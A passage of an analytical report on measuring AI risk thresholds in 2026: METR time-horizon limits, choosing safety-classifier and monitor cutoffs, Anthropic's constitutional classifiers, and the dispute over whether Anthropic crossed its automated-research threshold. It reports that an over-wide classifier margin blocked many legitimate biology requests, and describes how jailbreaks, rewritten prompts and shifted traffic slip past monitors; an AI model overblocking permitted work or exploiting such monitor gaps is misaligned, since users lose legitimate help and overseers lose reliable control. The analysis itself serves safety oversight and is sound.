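Since 2024, models have become too capable for many of the tests meant to establish the upper limit of what they can do. In 2024, METR suggested that a model with a measured time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in training. By November 2026, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

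A test suite can estimate a model's horizon only if it includes tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a safety framework had set a threshold in that range, the result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. In item-response theory terms, nearly all the tasks had become the kind that a model at the threshold solves 99% of the time.

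The estimates also depend more on assumptions when there is little data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those of earlier ones.

METR then expanded its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks, as Faisal reports, but their human completion times are mostly estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. The suite also has a few tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged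 none of these evaluations good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Because the suite has so few tasks that call for judgement, METR can't easily predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Measuring directly how much AI speeds up research, instead of using test tasks, has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any comparison based on the time each task takes.

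Adding longer tasks, which models sometimes fail, gives an estimate the failures it needs and removes some of the noise, but it also introduces possible errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such errors matter in METR's data. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Including failed human attempts, which METR's analysis had left out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

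The rate of progress was much more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasters, but most capability thresholds are set at a level of capability, not a rate of progress. Faisal reports that horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that pace, an error in the horizon by a factor of 2.3 makes the estimated date of crossing a threshold wrong by more than four months.

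## Safety classifiers as a test of the rival views

A safety classifier makes the same kind of decision as an assessor of a whole model, but it does so thousands of times a day, at a cutoff its operator knows exactly. People can label a sample of those decisions and count the errors, which gives researchers far more data for comparing the rival views than assessments of whole models do. A false alarm is a harmless request that the classifier flags, and a miss is a harmful request that it passes.

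### From a score to a decision

If a classifier's score is a well-calibrated probability of harm, the operator can choose cutoffs based on the losses from the two errors. Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 100 to a miss, 2 to wrongly blocking a request, and 0.1 to a human review, which always finds the right answer. If a request has probability s of being harmful, the expected loss is 100s for passing it, 2(1 − s) for blocking it, and 0.1 for reviewing it. The operator should therefore pass requests that score below 0.1%, block those above 95%, and review everything in between.

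Without reviewers, the operator would have a single cutoff of about 2%. An error that moved a request from 1.5% to 2.5% would then change the decision, whereas with reviewers it changes nothing.

The reviewer can also be another model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute reads Claude's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

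### What accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that passes every request is 99.99% accurate. A large increase in false alarms can also have little effect on accuracy. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts because its false-alarm rate is 1%. If the rate is instead 1.5%, the analysts get 750, but accuracy is only about half a percentage point lower.

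F1 is another common summary:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful requests caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, show the consequences for software that acts alone on a model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. The two errors there are acting on a wrong answer and asking for a needless review. With the cutoff that maximised F1, the software acted alone on 97.2% of 1,000 test items, and 39 of those actions were wrong. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the total is 0.42 reviews per item. A cutoff based on the costs brought this down to 0.25.

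AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff at all. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested several classifiers on prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack a model. Half of the test inputs were attacks. Qwen3Guard had an excellent AUC of 0.97, but when the researchers blocked only inputs that scored at least 0.15, it missed about 92% of the attacks. With a cutoff chosen from labelled examples, it missed about 15% and still passed 93% of the harmless inputs. (Both miss rates follow from the published shares of attacks among the inputs it passed.)

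Another model, Span-01, had an AUC of 0.29, worse than guessing, and neither of the two methods that used labelled data found an acceptable cutoff for it.

### Ranking errors and calibration errors

Qwen3Guard's scores ranked the inputs in nearly the right order, but the scores themselves were wrong. This is a calibration error, which an operator can fix by moving the cutoff. Span-01's scores ranked the inputs in the wrong order, which is a ranking error that no choice of cutoff can fix.

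Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a language model that predicts whether a simulated robot's push will cause an accident. The decision has the same form as a safety classifier's, although the model isn't one. The robot goes ahead if the predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a cutoff τ.

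Their measure of a bad decision is regret:

regret = |q* − τ| if the model's probability leads to the wrong action, and 0 otherwise.

In one case, the true probability of a hazard (q*) was 20% and the model predicted 36.7%. With a cutoff of 23%, the robot would wrongly hold back, and the regret would be 3 percentage points. It would still be 3 points if the model had predicted 90%, and zero if it had predicted 22%. Regret is the extra loss from a wrong decision at a single cutoff, and proper scores add up this loss over many cutoffs.

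The model was accurate at first. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge picked which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. This common training method moved probability onto outcomes that never occurred, including accidents. At the inherited cutoff of 23%, false alarms rose from 1.7% of cases to about 13%, while misses fell from 3.7% to zero. Average utility, defined as the chance of success minus three times the chance of a hazard, fell from 13.2 points to 10.3.

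Re-tuning the cutoff to between 42% and 46% brought utility back to 13.1–13.4, so nearly all of that loss came from calibration. But the model still ranked pushes somewhat worse. When the robot chose the best of several pushes without a cutoff, its regret was about 5 points higher than with a model that had learned from the same comparisons by a better method.

The inflated probabilities also acted as an accidental safety margin. When a hazard was nine times as important as a success, the distorted model beat the better-trained one by 5–6 points, though this advantage disappeared with more training data. At a ratio of three, the inflation hurt performance. This favours putting the margin in the decision rule, where the operator can change it when the relative importance of hazards changes. However, re-tuning the margin requires true outcomes, and Shi and colleagues point out that people use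 comparisons precisely when true outcomes are scarce.

### Cost ratios of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1

An operator with reliable probabilities can calculate the cutoff instead of tuning it. If a wrong automatic action causes a loss of C_e and a review causes a loss of C_r, software should act alone when its confidence exceeds 1 − C_r/C_e. The cutoff is 90% when a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review and 99% when it is a hundred times as bad.

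Brom and Weigang compared this theoretical cutoff with one fitted to data. Their task was intent classification, picking what a user is asking for from five options, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting harm. They used 1,000 items to fit cutoffs and correct the probabilities, and another 1,000 to test the result. The losses below are in reviews per item, so sending every item to a person would give a loss of 1.

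| Model | Cost ratio | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10 to 1 | Theoretical cutoff: 0.25 | Fitted cutoff: 0.23 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 100 to 1 | Theoretical cutoff: 0.59 | Fitted cutoff: 0.90 |
| Laya, not fine-tuned | 10 to 1 | Theoretical, raw probabilities: 0.99 | Theoretical, corrected probabilities: 0.79 |
| Laya, not fine-tuned | 100 to 1 | Theoretical, raw probabilities: 3.04 | Theoretical, corrected probabilities: 1.28 |

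At 10 to 1, the theoretical cutoff did almost as well as the fitted one for Jev, whose probabilities were fairly well calibrated. At 100 to 1, the fitted cutoff did much worse on new data. The fine-tuned model was right about 97% of the time, so the fitting data contained few errors, and only a handful of those came with very high confidence. Moving the cutoff past one of them changes the apparent loss by 0.1 per item, so the fitted cutoff depends on where a few errors happened to fall.

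The theoretical cutoff fails when the probabilities near it are wrong. For the model without fine-tuning, the raw probabilities made automation three times as costly as reviewing everything. Correcting the probabilities helped a great deal, but at 100 to 1, automation was still worse than no automation.

The correction, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, so it may not fix those near a 99% cutoff. For an English version of Laya, it raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, though the increase comes from only five wrong actions instead of one.

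These results support choosing the cutoff by the cost of the wrong action, but they also show how unreliable a score concentrated at one extreme cutoff can be. A score with broader weights, such as the Beta weights from medicine, uses more of the data. Brom and Weigang recommend first using a proper score to calibrate the probabilities, then using the costs to set the cutoff. Adjusting the probabilities to minimise cost would distort the numbers that the cutoff formula needs.

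### One classifier at three levels of strictness

An operator may also need to change what counts as harmful. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, note that X allows labelled adult content while some Reddit communities restrict it. Their benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, all in English. Annotators sorted them into five levels of severity. Of the benchmark's three policies, the strict one allows only benign content, the moderate one also allows low-severity content, and the loose one forbids only the top two levels.

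Ding and colleagues' classifier, FlexGuard, gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100. An operator can take the cutoffs from the scoring instructions (20, 40 and 60) or tune them on a small labelled set. The table shows F1 scores for prompts. The last row is calculated from the shares of each severity level in the benchmark.

| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cutoffs from the instructions | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
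| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned cutoffs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard, tuned cutoffs | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues treat the older classifiers' falling scores as evidence that these classifiers cope badly with changes in policy. But part of the fall occurs because F1 drops as harmful items become rarer, and only a quarter of the items are harmful under the loose policy, compared with half under the strict one. A classifier that caught 80% of harmful items and flagged 15% of harmless ones under both policies would have an F1 of 82 under the strict policy and 71 under the loose one.

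Another classifier, LlamaGuard3, had an F1 score of exactly 66.7 under the strict policy, which suggests that tuning for F1 had produced a cutoff that flags everything. F1 alone doesn't show an operator that this has happened.

FlexGuard's lead under the loose policy is still real, because all the classifiers were tested on the same items. It is also evidence for scoring the whole range evenly in training, since FlexGuard's training rewarded accurate severity scores at every level as well as the right category of harm. When the researchers removed the reward for accurate scores, the average F1 for prompts fell from 81.8 to 69.7. If a developer expects its policy to change, a classifier trained to recognize only one boundary will be a poor starting point.

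### Capping an error rate in advance

Operators can also choose a cutoff so that one kind of error stays below a stated limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did this for monitors that watch a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a cutoff. To cap false alarms at a rate ε, the operator takes n labelled safe cases, finds the share R that each possible cutoff would wrongly flag, and picks the highest cutoff for which

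nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The cap then holds on average over all the sets of n cases the operator might have drawn. A stricter version replaces the left side with an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate. The cap then holds for the operator's own set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but the monitor raises fewer alarms. Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

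False alarms stayed within their caps on both sets of harmful conversations tested, but the monitors' catch rates varied widely. They caught close to 100% of harmful conversations on FineHarm, where the underlying classifier had trained on similar data, but never reached 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where they used the general-purpose Llama Guard. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false positives alone doesn't bound the rate of missed unsafe cases.

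Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version that caps misses instead, but only for detecting wrong answers to maths problems. Misses stayed within the cap, but strict caps produced many false alarms. A developer more worried about misses should choose this version, and can then judge from the false alarms how much it needs a better classifier.

Messoudi and Mansar capped a third quantity, the share of harmful inputs among those that the system allows. Across six datasets, four of them about moderation or safety, they tried three ways of choosing a cutoff for limits between 5% and 50%. (The other two datasets involved filtering irrelevant documents.)

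| How the cutoff was chosen | How often new data exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Trust the scores as probabilities | 42.0% |
| Pick the most useful cutoff that met the limit on labelled data | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% |

Learn Then Test checks possible cutoffs in a fixed order and accepts each one only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its true error rate is over the limit. It stops at the first failure. The second method exceeds the limit about half the time because it stops where the estimated error rate only just meets the limit.

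The extra safety made the classifiers less useful. Learn Then Test found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of 282 attempts, and at a limit of 5% it succeeded in 10 of 47. In Brom and Weigang's experiments, using this method to promise 99% accuracy cut the decisions Jev made automatically in Portuguese from 848 per 1,000 to 338.

This is the strongest evidence for fixing error rates in advance, since the limits mostly held on new data of the same kind. Learn Then Test also works like a safety margin whose size depends on the amount of data. It can't determine whether the operator should set the limit at 5% or 0.5%, because that depends on how much harm the errors would do.

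### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published error figures for classifiers that protect its Claude models. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), found that these classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The increase was not statistically significant.

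The second generation is the two-stage system, which starts with a probe that takes little computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 go to the second classifier and 50 are refused. This fits the cost argument well. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, so the first cutoff can be low, while a false alarm at the second stage affects a user.

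The evidence on misses is harder to interpret. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the new system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attempt that succeeded on seven would still count as a failed attack, so the result doesn't give a miss rate to compare with the 0.05%.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely to be benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

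The margin blocked many legitimate biology requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the blocks on biology requests by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company rewrote the rules, described the benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can shrink the margin without letting through as much harm as a higher cutoff would.

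### Disputed labels, rare harms and attackers

Every error rate above depends on labels that people may dispute. When Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, human reviewers agreed with a language model's labels for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. A senior annotator settled disagreements between the reviewers, but another company's annotators might settle them differently. Disputes are probably most common between neighbouring levels of severity, where the cutoffs are.

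Test sets also contain a far higher share of harmful inputs than real traffic does. About half of the inputs in Messoudi and Mansar's safety datasets were harmful. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, a system that allows every request would easily meet a limit of 5% harmful requests among those allowed. A meaningful limit would have to be far lower, and, as with clean test runs, confirming it would take a lot of data. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one allowed request in 100,000 is harmful, an operator would have to label about 230,000 allowed requests and find none harmful.

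A fixed cutoff can produce different error rates when a system's use changes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from one collection of chats, WildChat. The same cutoffs flagged 2.0–3.6% of prompts from another collection, LMSYS. Raising the cutoffs to bring that rate back to 1% made the monitors miss more of what they should have caught. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 162 of 344 test requests with the WildChat cutoff and 270 with the LMSYS cutoff, though each cutoff had a 1% false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts used to set it. In Brom and Weigang's study, a cutoff chosen in English to ensure 95% accuracy did so in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

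Adjusting a classifier's cutoff doesn't fix errors that arise elsewhere. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied models that fail to refuse harmful prompts in less common languages. It used a classifier that, when triggered, pushes the model towards refusal. The harmful prompts that the models still answered and the harmless ones they newly refused both tended to lie near the classifier's boundary. A better cutoff would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures. In Qwen's, the classifier had usually recognised the harmful prompt, but the model answered it anyway.

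Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs after the operator has set the cutoff. A guarantee based on last month's requests offers little assurance about prompts rewritten to score below it. Brom and Weigang found that a single typo could overturn an answer that a model had given with 99.99% confidence, so extra room around the cutoff may not stop a determined attacker.

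Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 16 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and an operator can ban the account. So the error that matters is the chance of missing the whole campaign, which labels on single requests can't measure.

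## When the estimate falls on the line: Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold in 2026

A classifier's operator makes thousands of decisions and can check a sample of them, but in 2026 Anthropic had only one decision to make about its own rate of progress. One estimate was just 1.5% below the threshold. People disagreed about whether the company had crossed it, and it was unclear how much crossing it would matter.

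### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
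2. Automated research or engineering must plausibly be a major cause of the doubling. A doubling that came mainly from more staff or computing power, for example, wouldn't count.
3. If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

A doubling means two ordinary years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings 3 times as much training compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, which together multiply the "effective" scale by 9. A doubled year would multiply it by 81.

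The choice of baseline can decide a close case. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as its earlier average, but the fastest extended stretch was 10% faster than that average. Measured against that stretch, progress is only 1.73 times as fast.

Anthropic described its April revision of this threshold as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes. Its July revision excluded constant or slowing progress because such a trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors at an ever faster pace. This reason is sensible, but the new wording took effect on 8 July, and outside evaluators later judged whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold as of 15 July.

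### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

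Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic still called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

On 5 November, the evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner and Brinsa both report that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

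At 1.97 times the old rate, a year's progress would previously have taken 11 days less than two years. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

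- Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.
- METR's overall judgement was a speed-up of about two on well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.
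- It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR derived the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures for the period up to July, and the 1.9 from benchmark data up to October. Their closeness is weak evidence that either is right, especially since the benchmarks are becoming too easy.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly over the next few days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its business risks in a securities filing, the S-1. Zinner compared the successive versions.

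| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October, first filing | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
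| 10 November, second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not by its current models |

The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where research is heading. The phrase "observe or expect" allows for both. Including "expect" is also useful because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished.

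Outsiders can't check the expectation, however. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them, along with important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. Overall, it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

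### The rival rules applied to the same numbers

The table applies two decision rules to four estimates. It assumes that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and has the same proportional uncertainty as the upper half of METR's interval (from 1.9 to 2.8). The last column uses the earlier margin formula on a logarithmic scale with an action cutoff of 5%, which means acting on any estimate above 1.44. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 1.7 was Anthropic's estimate before the latest internal models could be included.

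| Estimate | Above two? | Chance that the true figure is above two | Act, with a margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97, from Anthropic's figures for July | No | 47% | Yes |
| 1.9, METR's main AECI estimate | No | 40% | Yes |
| 1.7, without the latest internal models | No | 21% | Yes |
| 1.4, with all developers' models | No | 4% | No |

A company that only compared its best estimate with the line would wait in all four cases. With a 40% chance of a crossing, waiting is better only if a missed crossing is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to believe here, because Anthropic would lose relatively little by acting a few months too early. The policy doesn't require it to stop development when it meets this threshold. The company plans instead to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and improve its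 search for jailbreaks.

The estimate of 1.4 matters more than the gap between 1.97 and 2. To explain it, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An assessor who gives the estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 equal weight would put the chance of crossing the threshold at 22%, still well above the cutoff, so only someone confident in the lower estimate would wait.

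A scoring rule can't settle the decision, since nobody can calculate a score until a later study establishes the July figure. Even then, the result could be misleading, because no study of this kind could reliably tell 1.99 from 2.01. Suppose one assessor gave a 10% chance that the figure was above two, and another gave 60%. If the later study finds 1.99, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.36, and the first assessor does better because lower scores are better. If it finds 2.01, the scores are 0.81 and 0.16, and the second does better.

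With the ordinary CRPS, the same change in the finding would alter the first assessor's score by only about 0.016. A company in Anthropic's position should therefore not put all the weight at T. A bell-shaped weight still emphasises the threshold, but it should be at least as wide as the likely error in the later study.

The word "expect" also makes scoring difficult, because Anthropic may have honestly expected a doubling in November 2026 even if progress slows in 2027. A grader could check this expectation if the company stated the probability that AECI will rise at least twice as fast as the baseline over the next year. If the number is too sensitive to publish, Anthropic could leave it with METR and release it later.

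### Does the risk jump at two?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without access to the unredacted assessment. The essay also explains why a doubling of progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Much of overall progress comes from training compute, which AI hasn't made grow faster, so all of the acceleration has to come from AI speeding up the search for better algorithms.

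In Anthropic's example, compute still grows 3-fold in a year, but overall progress is twice as fast, so the yearly gain is 81-fold instead of 9-fold. Algorithms must then improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one, since 27 is 3³. In general, if overall progress is s times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2s − 1 times as fast.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and the supply of compute doesn't grow when they work faster. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic figure, or (2s − 1)².

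| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2.1 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Cotra raises the required figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, though METR considers this very loose evidence.

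The figures in the last column rise steeply, but they don't jump at two. If risk does jump, it happens when acceleration becomes self-reinforcing, which requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. That could happen at an overall speed-up of 1.5 or 4, or not at all, so a speed-up that has levelled off at 2.5 is probably less dangerous than one that is at 1.7 and climbing. Anthropic's third condition, about even greater acceleration, addresses self-reinforcing acceleration much more directly than the factor of two does.

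Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but most of the evidence is not public. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

METR's review is also evidence against a jump in risk at a factor of two, since it found that a crossing was plausible and the risk was low. METR calls the line an "early warning threshold", which seems fair. Risk also changed in the same period for reasons unrelated to this threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

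If risk rises smoothly, mistaking 2.03 for 1.97 understates the danger by about as much as mistaking 1.56 for 1.50. The first error deserves more weight only because the company has promised to act at two, so the case for threshold weighting is weaker if crossing the line changes little of what the company does.

### Who should judge a close estimate

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They know more than outsiders, but they also have a stake in the answer. In a share offering, rapid progress may attract investors, while reaching a safety threshold may worry them, so it isn't obvious whether that stake favors a higher or lower estimate.

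Outside reviewers such as METR can find gaps in a company's argument. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, which became the central issue later in the year. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

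In both February and November, then, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but thought the company had argued its case poorly. The reviews gave readers a more accurate picture of the evidence, but no clear sign that they changed what Anthropic did. (Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold three days before METR published its November review.)

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers models that the company has concluded are past the automated research threshold. So if Anthropic decides in a close case that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to get outsiders to review that decision. The November determination may not trigger the requirement either, because it rests on expected progress and Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold.

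There are other routes to a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request one, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August report. Employees can also object if they think a published report hides too much. But in July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the fully unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees.

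A better rule would require a review whenever the estimated chance of crossing the threshold exceeds a low figure, such as 5%. The August estimate would easily have triggered a review.

The reviewer's rights also matter. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report. It made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. For the November work, METR could at least disclose when a redaction affected its findings. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work.

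A public body with legal powers wouldn't need a company's goodwill to see its evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. That would let more people examine the redacted forecasts, but it wouldn't make them easy to interpret. METR found that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, an independent judge may well have to report that nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

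### Replacing the line with expected harm

Anthropic had lost some confidence in sharp thresholds before this dispute. Its February 2026 policy rewrite described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is close enough to a threshold to cause concern but available tests can't show whether the model has crossed it. The current policy relies less on lists of required safeguards and more on whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe.

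A company could go further and act on expected harm. For each possible speed-up, it would multiply the probability by the harm that extra safeguards would prevent, add up the results, and compare the total with the cost of the safeguards. Suppose the harm prevented is 1.2 × (s − 1)², in units of that cost. If the speed-up is known to be exactly 1.9, the safeguards prevent a harm of 0.97 and aren't quite worthwhile. If 1.9 is only the average of the possibilities, with a standard deviation of 0.33 (about what METR's interval implies), the expected harm prevented is

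1.2 × (0.9² + 0.33²) = 1.10,

and the company should act. Uncertainty makes a difference here because high speed-ups add more harm than low ones remove. The company needs no threshold at two and no separate margin.

A Bayesian network extends the calculation to a chain of causes. It is a diagram of linked events, with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. In this example, which uses invented figures, there is a 40% chance that progress has doubled. Safeguards fall behind 30% of the time if it has, and 10% of the time if it hasn't. Severe harm follows in 2% of cases when safeguards fall behind, and in 0.1% otherwise.

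| What the company learns or does | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.44% |
| Learns that progress has doubled | 0.67% |
| Learns that progress has not doubled | 0.29% |
| Halves the chance that safeguards fall behind if progress has doubled | 0.33% |

Stronger safeguards would reduce the risk, whereas learning that progress hasn't doubled would only lower the estimate of it. A company with these beliefs should probably spend less effort on deciding whether 1.97 is really 2, and more on its safeguards.

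Basing thresholds on expected harm could also make them comparable between companies. Doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic may pose a different level of danger than doubling it at a company that was progressing more slowly. If developers agreed on a maximum acceptable chance of severe harm, each could use its own tests to estimate whether it was within that limit.

### The advantages of a fixed line

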